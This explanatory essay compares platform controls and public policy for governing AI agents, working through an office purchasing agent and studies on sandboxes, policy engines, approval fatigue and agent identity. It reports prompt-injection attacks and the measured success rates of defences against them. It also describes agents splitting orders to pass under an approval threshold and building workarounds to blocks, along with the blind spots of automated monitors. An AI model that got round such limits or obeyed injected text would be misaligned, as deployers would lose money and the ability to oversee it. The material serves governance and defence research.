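# Governing AI agents through platform design or public policy

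## AI agents, platforms and the two kinds of control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a payment service. A chatbot drafts a letter for a person to send, while an agent can also send it, read the reply and place the order the reply calls for. The agent may spend money before anyone checks its work. Companies and governments have two broad ways to limit what agents do. They can build limits into the technical systems that agents run on and pass through, or they can use public authority in the form of statutes, liability for harm, official standards and guidance.

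OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). People now use agents widely to produce software, conduct business and automate everyday personal tasks (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Groups of agents are also beginning to work across organisations. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this compounds the risk of a single agent into a risk that several organisations share.

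Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an office vending machine. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run the machine, with instructions to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found specialty drinks that the staff liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who prompted it for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version, with a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system was then tried at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Both trials date from 2025 and newer models are more capable, but the failures are still instructive because each was a purchase, a discount or a gift that had already cost somebody money.

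### An order for printer paper

A simple purchase shows who is involved when an agent acts. An office manager tells her firm's AI purchasing agent to restock the printer room for next month and spend no more than €400. She is the user, the person on whose instructions the agent acts. Her firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own activities.

The agent's software passes her instruction to an AI model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model provider is the company that trains and supplies the model. The agent developer, which the EU AI Act calls the system provider, is whoever wrote the standing instructions, chose the tools and connected them to the model. The model returns a plan: read the stock spreadsheet, compare prices at two suppliers, fill a basket, pay. According to Kolt, agents differ from language models that only produce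 content because they take an open-ended goal, make a plan and act on it through outside tools.

The model produces only text, so it cannot open a website by itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as the supplier, the brand of paper and the number of boxes. Another program, the agent runtime, reads the request and carries it out. The runtime is a platform, meaning a technical system that an agent runs on or must pass through to act. The cloud service that hosts the runtime, the supplier's website and the payment network are also platforms. The order for ten boxes of paper passes through all of them, and someone could have set up any of them to stop the order or have a person check it first.

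The website sends back a confirmation, a new price or an error message. The runtime adds this to the text that the model is working from, and the model selects the next step. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is done or something halts it. A dishonest seller can exploit the loop by hiding instructions in a product page in the hope that the model will follow them, which engineers call prompt injection. The supplier never chose to use an agent and is a third party, as are the courier and the smaller customer who finds the paper sold out.

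One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI supplied both the model and the agent in Operator, and Anthropic was both model provider and deployer in the first vending-machine trial. More often, unrelated parties hold them. Suppose the agent orders a hundred boxes by mistake. The model misread the spreadsheet, the developer built in no confirmation step, the firm set no cap on the card, and the supplier shipped a strange order without calling to check. Any of them could have prevented the mistake, though none saw everything that had gone wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

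Kolt raises the same difficulty with a more ambitious task, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user's one-sentence instruction doesn't establish whether the agent may use any platform it can reach, when it must check back with the user, whether it may hand part of the job to another agent, or who is liable if someone gets hurt. The answers have to come from somewhere else.

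### Platform controls, policy instruments and the word "policy"

A platform control is a limit, check or record that is built into a platform and applies to an agent's actions. In the paper order, a €400 ceiling on the payment card is a limit, a pop-up that asks the manager to approve the basket is a check, and a log of every tool call is a record. The definition excludes the model provider's training, which may make a model less prone to overspend, because training changes what the model proposes rather than what happens to the proposal.

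Computer scientists have suggested many such controls. *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists several, including human approval for certain actions, automatic monitoring, a way to shut an agent down, and IDs that let users and auditors see which agent did what. Some proposals would also make certain actions reversible, which might mean giving buyers time to cancel a purchase.

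A policy instrument is a tool of public authority, such as a statute, liability rule, official standard, disclosure duty, licence or formal guidance. The term comes from the study of public administration. *Procedural policy tools in theory and practice*, a survey of that field, quotes the political scientist Evert Vedung's definition of policy instruments as "the set of techniques by which governmental authorities wield their power" to win support and bring about social change. The survey also describes how Christopher Hood sorted these techniques by the four resources a government can draw on, which are information (which he called "nodality", for the government's place at the centre of social networks), authority, treasure and organisation. All four could apply to the purchasing agent. A ministry might publish guidance on automated buying, a legislature might require a log, a public buyer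 might pay only for agents that keep one, and a state laboratory might test them.

The same survey distinguishes substantive tools, which act on goods and services directly, from procedural tools, which change how governments make and carry out policy, such as advisory committees, public hearings and rules about who may take part. It argues that scholars have neglected procedural tools. This criticism has some merit for AI agents. If a statute requires agents to carry an ID "in line with technical standards", who sits on the standards committee may affect the outcome more than the statute's wording.

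Discussions of this subject are often confused because "policy" has three meanings. To a legislator, it means public rules. To the firm's finance department, it means the company's written rules, such as buying at reasonable prices and getting approval for unusual orders. To an engineer, it means a machine rule, which software can apply to an action, such as "if the total exceeds 400, hold the order and notify the manager". Engineers call the software that applies these rules a policy engine. When a vendor promises that its agent is "policy-compliant", this may mean only that the agent's actions passed the machine rules. The actions may still be unlawful, or not what the finance department intended. For example, if the machine rule treats only orders over €400 as unusual, an unusual order for €390 would go through without approval.

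### Design as a source of rules

The idea that a technical design can work like a rule predates AI agents by decades. Reidenberg (1997), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that rules about information come from technology as well as from law and government regulation. Technological capabilities and design choices impose rules on the people who use a network, through network designs, standards and system configurations. Even users' own preferences create local defaults. Reidenberg called these rules "Lex Informatica" and urged policymakers to understand, consciously recognise and encourage them. Defaults can set rules for agents too. A runtime that ships with approval requests switched off in effect sets a purchasing rule for every firm that never opens the settings page.

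Katyal (2022) describes Reidenberg's theory as the backbone of Lawrence Lessig's later and better-known book, *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), an article published the same year as the book, sets out four kinds of constraint on behaviour. Law constrains through the threat of punishment by a government, and social norms through punishment by a community. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, by which Lessig meant the physical world as people find it, constrains because walls are solid and heavy things are hard to lift. On a computer network, software and hardware take the place of architecture, and Lessig called them "code". All four constrain the office manager. Fraud is a crime, colleagues would talk if she bought gold-plated staplers, such staplers are expensive, and the card declines anything over €400.

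Law and norms mostly take effect after someone has acted, whereas a physical constraint, such as the brick wall in Lessig's example, takes effect at once. These constraints can still serve the same end. *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) uses the theft of car radios as an example. A state could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could electronically lock each radio to a single car so that it stops working if removed. Either might end the thefts, but the lock is probably cheaper, and a life sentence for stealing a radio would be barbaric.

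Lessig's most useful addition here was that law can work through the other three constraints. A government that wants people to wear seatbelts can order them to. It can also pay for advertisements that make people feel foolish for not wearing them, subsidise lower insurance premiums for people who do, or require cars that will not start until the belt is fastened. Lessig called the order direct regulation and the other methods indirect. In 1999 he expected regulation through code to be the most effective kind online. Congress had already used this method when it required telephone companies to choose a network design that allowed wiretapping, after digital networks had made wiretapping difficult.

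Lessig warned about this power: "Indirection misdirects responsibility." His example was a Reagan administration order that stopped doctors in federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. A patient would probably mistake the government's position for her doctor's medical opinion. Lessig objected to indirect regulation only when people cannot tell that someone made a choice, or who made it. A speed bump is also indirect, but drivers know it was put there deliberately.

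Later writers accepted the broad idea but disputed the categories. In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) objected to treating software as a kind of architecture. Like a wall, software works automatically and immediately, preventing a forbidden act rather than punishing it afterwards. But it is also plastic, because programmers can implement almost any system they can describe precisely, and in that respect it is closer to law. Grimmelmann identified four consequences. First, software applies hard-edged rules and handles loose standards such as "reasonable" badly. Second, it can hide the line between what it allows and what it forbids. Third, people cannot ignore it. Fourth, it can fail suddenly, because hackers can exploit its plasticity and no person reviews each result. The €390 of live fish illustrates the first consequence. AI agents make the fourth more pressing, since an agent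 may exploit the same flaw many times before anyone checks.

Murray and Scott (2002), in *Controlling the new media*, reworked the four constraints as hierarchy, competition, community and design. They counted fifteen forms of control, four pure and eleven that combine two or more of these, and mostly found hybrids in practice. They thought the habit of favouring one basis of regulation over the others fitted neither the evidence nor good institutional design.

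### Who decides the rule, and what enforces it

Cohen (2023) describes Lessig's scheme as a "simple, flat taxonomy" of forces, each supposedly "different in kind and origin." Here, a rule's origin is whoever decided it, and its kind is the means of enforcing it. Lessig's seatbelt example shows that the two can vary independently, and a small grid can lay out the combinations.

| | People enforce it (courts, officials, managers) | Software enforces it |
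|---|---|---|
| **A public authority decides it** | A statute against fraud | A limit on serial copying in digital audio recorders, which a US statute requires |
| **A private party decides it** | A firm's written purchasing rules | The same firm's €400 ceiling on its agent's card |

Real cases are messier than the grid, and three of them put some strain on it.

Suppose a legislature requires every commercial agent to have a stop button. This combines public policy, because a legislature decided it, with architecture, because software halts the agent. The requirement contains two rules, which are enforced differently. The developer must fit the button, and a regulator or court enforces this with penalties. The agent must halt when someone presses it, and software enforces that. An engineer will still decide whatever the statute doesn't specify, such as whether the agent should cancel an order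 or merely do nothing further if the manager presses the button after the order has gone out but before the supplier has shipped it. Similarly, Congress required televisions to include the V-Chip, a blocking device, but the industry itself supplied the ratings that the chip read. Such mandates are also limited in open-source software, where Lessig pointed out that users remain free to remove a feature the government requires.

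A website's terms of service reverse the arrangement. A private company writes the rule, perhaps "no automated purchasing", and if an agent buys something anyway, the company's formal remedy is to go to a public court. The court considers whether there was a mistake, what remedies the law allows, and whether public policy forbids enforcing the term at all. (In 2025, AI Frontiers listed whether an agent's click binds the firm behind it as an open question.) But the company can also program its site to turn agents away, which doesn't require a judge's agreement. In 1999 some theorists were calling such software restrictions a form of contract, since users accept them when they sign up. Lessig, who taught contract law, replied that a lion resembles a cat, but that one would still be foolish to let a child play with it. People will call both the written ban and the software block "the site's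 policy", and the two may have the same author and nearly the same content, but only the ban has to get past a court before it takes effect.

Voluntary industry protocols are the hardest of the three to classify. The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how they communicate with one another; *Law at the Speed of AI* describes both as maturing quickly. Companies can choose whether to adopt these protocols. Once a supplier has adopted one, an agent that formats its messages differently can't connect, so the format is self-enforcing. If most suppliers adopt the same protocol, market pressure leaves agent developers little real choice. Reidenberg would have recognised this as rule-making, although no legislature took part. Recommendations in a protocol's documentation, such as asking a person before each purchase,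 lack this force because an agent that ignores them can still connect. If a government later made the protocol compulsory, the rule would then come from the government, even though the code could stay the same.

"Architecture versus policy" is therefore a badly formed choice, because "architecture" refers to what enforces a rule and public "policy" refers to who decided it. People who set the two against each other are usually comparing opposite corners of the grid, private rules that software enforces and public rules that courts enforce, and they then switch between the two questions as they argue. Software's ability to block a payment before the money moves is a matter of enforcement and doesn't depend on who wrote the rule. Voters can remove a legislature but not the engineers at a payment company, and this difference in who writes the rules remains whether a court or a computer applies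 them.

The confusion predates agents. The president of an internet business once wrote to a magazine to complain that Lessig had used "regulation" for the work of programmers as well as governments, when programmers "do not carry guns and badges". Lessig replied that the writer had conceded the main point, that both control people's behaviour, and simply preferred one to the other. That is fair as far as it goes, but the letter also had a point, because it matters who sets a rule. The office manager's card has the same €400 limit whether her finance department, her bank or her parliament chose it, but if she needs €450 of paper, she has to know which of them to ask.

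## How a platform limits, identifies and records an agent

Several controls can apply in turn when the office manager's agent orders paper. The firm decides in advance what the agent may do. A sandbox confines the agent's software, a policy engine compares each tool call with the firm's machine rules, and a person decides the cases that the rules hold back. A log records the whole process. If the order still goes wrong, someone can halt the agent and try to undo what it did. Each control uses different information and can't catch a mistake that its information doesn't reveal.

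### Delegated authority and the sandbox

Delegated authority means the specific, limited and revocable permissions that a user or deployer gives an agent. The purchasing agent might have permission to read the stock spreadsheet, order from two suppliers and charge one card until the end of the month. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish limits on tasks ("restock the printer room") from limits on resources (this spreadsheet, that card). Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it only has to check whether a resource is on a list. Tasks are harder to specify because nobody can list in advance every operation that restocking a printer room might involve. They therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation. A user could describe the limits in plain English, a language model could translate them into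 formal rules, and the user would check the translation before it took effect. They did not settle how reliably models would translate the limits.

Resource limits hold even if somebody tricks the model, but they don't govern how the agent uses what it has. An agent allowed to order from a supplier can still order the wrong thing. Many firms lack even these limits. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. A firm that runs three agents on one key can't withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the other two.

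A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files the agent's software can change, which network addresses it can reach and which system privileges it holds, whatever the model outputs. NVIDIA launched one in September 2026 that can quarantine an escaping agent from separate hardware, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. But a sandbox has no information about the purpose of an action. If a supplier's website is on the permitted list, the sandbox allows an order for a hundred boxes of paper as well as an order for one.

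Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how a sandbox affects coding agents' ability to complete tasks. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks, with three attempts at each, under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents could reach little more than a fixed list of 205 internet domains, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator privileges. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Part of the drop in success was inevitable, because seven of the tasks required something that the restrictions forbade. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The researchers didn't test how much security the restrictions provided.

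The agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, the extra cost came almost entirely from agents building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code when they couldn't download it. Firms want this persistence when the workaround is legitimate, but less so when the obstacle is an approval threshold.

### Rules on single orders and on running totals

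The policy engine sits between the model and its tools, and it allows each proposed action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Suppose the firm adds a rule that orders above €200 need the manager's approval, and she asks for €900 worth of paper and toner. The agent splits the purchase into five orders of €180. It may not be trying to evade the rule, since the supplier's website may have rejected a large basket. The engine compares each order with the €200 limit and passes all five, so the firm spends €900 without anyone's approval. If the rule instead applies to the running total, the engine passes the first order but holds the second for the manager, because it would bring the total to €360.

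Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal model that captures the difference. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it takes on a task, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each step has a type, an input and an output, and the type is a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. A policy function is a machine rule that gives a score to the step the agent proposes to take next:

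π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and whatever the firm has registered about it. Pᵢ is the path so far, s\* is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents. The score is the probability that the action would break the rule. The function must be deterministic, always giving the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

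Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it allows the order because this agent may place orders. The €200 rule on single orders also uses the amount, and the rule on the running total needs the path as well. If the agent handed the five orders to five other agents, each of their paths would show only €180, and the engine would need the shared record to find the total. This scheme doesn't count an instruction to the model, such as "never split an order", as a policy function. The instruction makes splitting less likely, but it can't block a split order if the model proposes one.

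The policy engine applies every rule and combines the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

Two rules with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on this score, the engine lets the action pass, pauses to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks the action and ends the task. The firm aims to get as much value as possible from completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations within a "risk budget". The goal needs both parts because an engine that blocked every action would permit no violations but complete no tasks.

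Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine may block an action that no single rule would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula is also exact only if violations of different rules are independent, but a very large order would probably break both the rule on order size and the rule on the running total.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine. Even Kyvvu's product treats the scores as ratings of severity, because nobody yet has the data to show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real rules to be simple thresholds that return 0 or 1, like the two in the order example. For these rules the probabilities add little, and the useful part of the model is the list of inputs, which shows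 what information a rule needs.

Some experimental evidence supports rules that use the path. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so only the file's history reveals the violation. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which files derive from which. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, it cut the share of violations that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

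Someone who understands the firm's purchasing has to choose the period that a running total covers, because the engine can't. If the firm counts by the day, an agent that places one €180 order each morning never reaches the limit. If it counts by the month, a €30 order for staplers may need approval because of paper that the agent bought three weeks earlier. The engine must also receive every order, but an agent that can write and run its own code might reach the supplier without going through the engine. Kaptein and colleagues assume in their model that the agent stays within the governed environment, so the sandbox has to close off other routes.

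Firms' rules also do more than allow and forbid. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that widely used rule languages such as Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions. Their prototype adds obligations, which are duties that arise because the engine permitted something, and dispensations, which waive those duties. It also has explicit priorities for rules that conflict. Applied to the purchasing agent, the rules might look like this:

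| Type of rule | Example | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may order from two approved suppliers | Lets the order through |
| Prohibition | The agent may not buy gift cards | Blocks the order |
| Obligation | After any order, the agent must send finance the invoice within a day | Lets the order through, notes the duty and sends an alert if the deadline passes |
| Dispensation | The agent need not send an invoice if the supplier bills monthly | Cancels the duty |
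| Priority | Permission for emergency repairs overrides the ban on new suppliers | Applies the permission |

Software can enforce a prohibition by refusing the tool call, but it has no equivalent way to enforce an obligation. The prototype gives the agent the text of the obligation and alerts someone if the agent fails to fulfil it. An obligation works more like a law than like Lessig's brick wall, since the agent can break it and face the consequences afterwards.

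In preliminary tests on a single machine, the prototype reached each decision in under 10 milliseconds, though it only simulated credential checks. Joshi and colleagues concede that a programmer can imitate an obligation in Rego or Cedar with a separate rule that checks whether the agent did its duty. They call this a workaround, but it means the claim that existing languages can't express obligations is too strong. Their own notation is certainly clearer, which matters if a compliance officer has to read it.

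### What human approval costs

The policy engine passes doubtful cases to a person, who may know things the rules don't cover. The manager, for example, might know that the firm is about to move office and doesn't want a year's supply of toner. But an ordinary approval prompt shows only the next action, so a request for €180 of paper looks unremarkable even if it is the fifth that day.

Platforms try to ask for the user's approval only for some actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

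If a firm's agents make 400 requests a day and each takes 10 seconds to approve, someone still spends about 67 minutes a day on approvals. Ten seconds is optimistic, because when Hossain and colleagues also asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt. At that rate, 400 requests would take 109 minutes. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps on the screen, the median was 38.6 seconds, or more than four hours for 400 requests.

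The extra time led to better decisions. Half of the requests violated the user's original instructions, and the volunteers approved 55.0% of these with the conventional prompt but 32.5% with the log. Another screen gave the same facts as the log and added a sentence on the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps. With this screen, approvals of the violating requests fell to 24.2% and the median time fell to 33.2 seconds, although the drop in approvals compared with the plain log could be due to chance.

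People also stop reading approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in a test environment, so they risked less than programmers working on their own projects. Still, the gap is very large, and Anthropic also found that its real users approve 97% of permission prompts.

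Some users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both).

Standing rules might reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested them with 113 people who had no background in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading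 private data.

The group with standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but total time didn't reliably fall once Yan included the time spent writing rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed their decisions. When prompted, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. However, Yan's results don't show that asking people to approve every action works well over a long period, because 18 prompts are far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped catching anything.

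Automated review avoids fatigue but still makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second AI model that checks the agent's riskier actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. In tests on actions from real use, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

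Because the check doesn't read tool results, it also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The check uses a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time, so it doesn't meet Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that a policy function be deterministic. An auditor who reran the check might get a different answer.

### Logs, halts and rollbacks

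A log records what the agent proposed, what the rules and reviewers decided, and what then happened, but it can't prevent an action. A firm that uses somebody else's agent service may have no other control, because the service may supply logs but no way to intercept actions. How much an auditor can learn from a log depends on its design. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues records which rule applied and which version of the rules was in force, but it records only the names of a request's attributes, not their values. For example, it might show that an order had an amount without giving the amount. This protects confidential data but makes decisions harder to reconstruct. The log is also append-only but not tamper-evident, so an auditor couldn't prove that nobody had altered it.

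Kaptein and colleagues suggest a compromise on confidentiality, in which auditors have broad access to the record of decisions while the firm keeps tighter control over the contents of each step. But a log covers only what passes through the platform. The firm's log would record that the agent bought the last ten boxes of paper, but not that the smaller customer then couldn't buy any.

A halt stops the agent before its next action. A person can order it, an option the EU AI Act provides for in high-risk systems, or the platform can trigger it automatically. Anthropic's coding agent stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is available, the program ends. A firm also has to decide whether agents stop or carry on unchecked while the policy engine is down. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulators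 require guarantees.

Halting an agent doesn't recall an order it has already sent. For that the firm needs a rollback, which voids or undoes an action. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that banks already void fraudulent payments and that social media companies take down posts. Nobody can undo a physical injury, though. Rollbacks may also make developers and users less careful to prevent mistakes if somebody else bears the cost of reversing them. As one remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or a share of the loss. Sellers may still resist, because they can't plan their stock if orders are often voided.

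### Identifying an agent to outsiders

The firm's policy engine and log are of little use to the supplier, who can't see either. Chan and colleagues consider controls from the point of view of everyone an agent deals with. They use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that influence its dealings with the world, and they compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, as opposed to driving lessons. It has three functions:

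- **Attribution** links actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties.
- **Shaping interactions** covers systems through which people can intervene in an agent's actions, separate channels for agent traffic, and ways for agents to communicate and make binding commitments.
- **Response** covers the reporting of incidents and rollbacks.

Attribution begins with identity binding, a technical link between an agent or its actions and a legally responsible person or company, similar to a car's number plate. Somebody verifies the person's identity, then ties it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only when a court or another authorised party needs it. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could still expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, so identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

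A certificate contains claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, whether a person regularly reviews its actions and how it handles sensitive data. The certifier must be able to check these claims, and someone must revoke them when they are no longer true. Both steps can fail. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

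An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. It can carry the certificates and the link to a responsible person. It can also connect several agents that split a task, which would help an investigator trace the five orders of €180 to one source. Websites could use IDs to decide which agents to admit. But attackers can steal an ID or use one to pick out a valuable target. IDs are also of little use until other parties recognise them, while a firm can benefit from rollbacks and human review even if nobody else adopts them. But Chan and colleagues are unsure that the market will supply enough human review.

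South and colleagues propose building much of this from protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person authorise one online service to use their data on another, as when a calendar app reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a signed ID token with information about the person. In the proposed extension, the office manager would log in to an identity provider, which issues her ID token, and register her agent there. The agent would have its own ID token, perhaps describing its abilities and limits. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how anyone can check whether she has revoked it. The supplier would verify all three tokens before accepting an order.

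The supplier would then know that the customer is an AI agent acting for this manager and that an order for €180 is within its authority, but not whether the order is sensible. An agent hijacked by hostile text on a web page would still present the same valid tokens.

Chains of agents cause further problems. The purchasing agent might ask a second agent to compare prices, and the second might use a third. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, requires that no agent pass on more authority than it has, and recommends time limits. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that no production-ready standard covers multiple steps. Such a standard would still not settle who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission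 to act, but not whether the person who granted that permission had the authority to grant it.

### Prompt injection and the price of defences

Prompt injection, such as a dishonest seller's hidden instructions, is hard to prevent because the model receives both the manager's request and the seller's product page as text. Some defences are designed to help the model tell the two apart or to filter out hostile text. Others limit what the model can do if it is fooled.

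*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on the same 76 test tasks. With no defence and no attack, the agent completed 67.1% of the tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| A classifier that looks for injected text | 7.9% | 42.1% |
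| Choosing the agent's tools in advance | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Marking the untrusted text barely helped, as 40.2% of attacks still succeeded. The classifier stopped most attacks but also caused the agent to fail many ordinary tasks. The tool filter stopped slightly more attacks and didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. It uses a model to select the tools the task requires before the agent starts work, so hostile text that the agent reads later can't influence the choice. This is a simple form of delegated authority and has the same weakness, which is that it can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires.

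A low rate of successful attacks can be misleading on its own, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 4.2% of attacks succeeded against Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. When the researchers adapted their attack to Progent, 2.6% succeeded, though they cautioned that the adapted attack may have been weak. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found Progent hard to defeat. But on one of AutoDojo's two sets of tasks, two models completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent even when nobody attacked them, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it. Both models were old by 2026, and newer ones might cope better with the restrictions.

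Attackers can also try more than once. In a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), defences based on the model's instructions and a detector cut the success rate of a single attempt from 62.8% to 6.6%, but an attacker with up to 25 attempts always got through. This is partly because the simulation assumed that these defences weaken with each attempt. But even if each attempt independently had a 6.6% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. In the same simulation, combining external rules, human approval and tracking of untrusted data reduced the average harm from 6.69 to 0.23 on a ten-point scale.

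Newer models resist injection much better by themselves. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with Anthropic's automated check switched on. Without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still just 0.09%, so the check could reduce it very little. OpenAI's automated review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The comparison between the two companies may not hold, because the testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated its review system.

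External limits are useful even when a model is very resistant to attack, because they cap the loss when an attack succeeds. Suppose a purchasing agent can order only from two stationery suppliers and needs the manager's approval once its running total exceeds €200. If the agent is hijacked, it can waste at most €200 on stationery without that approval.

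## The argument for relying on platform design

If the office manager's firm had to choose between a €400 ceiling on its agent's card and a right to sue somebody when the agent overspends, it would probably take the ceiling. The argument for governing agents mainly through platform design generalises this preference. It has four premises:

1. Platform controls act before harm occurs, whereas courts and regulators mostly act afterwards.
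2. They can check every action an agent takes, at the speed at which it acts.
3. The companies that operate platforms know them better than any regulator does.
4. Controls spread with the product, across borders and without new statutes.

Someone can hold one of these premises without accepting the others. *Law at the Speed of AI*, for example, calls for checks at machine speed but opposes letting AI companies run them.

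### Acting before the harm

Unlike an order for ninety unwanted boxes of paper, an agent's email sending a customer list to a stranger can't be undone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues from data protection law that companies therefore can't rely on reviewing an AI system's decisions and must use technical means to restrict what it can process. It cites a ruling that a company breached its duty and created the circumstances for the harm by deploying an AI system without such restrictions. It also concedes that ways to correct an autonomous system that misbehaves are still being researched. This supports tight limits, since a firm that can't reliably correct its agent can still deny it access to the customer list.

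However, software can block an action in advance only if it can recognise it in advance. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considered a case in which an AI assistant writes small programs that must never open a certain safe, and a gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper may use any finite rulebook, as long as each approval rests on finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proved that no such rulebook can approve every program that never opens the safe without also approving one that opens it.

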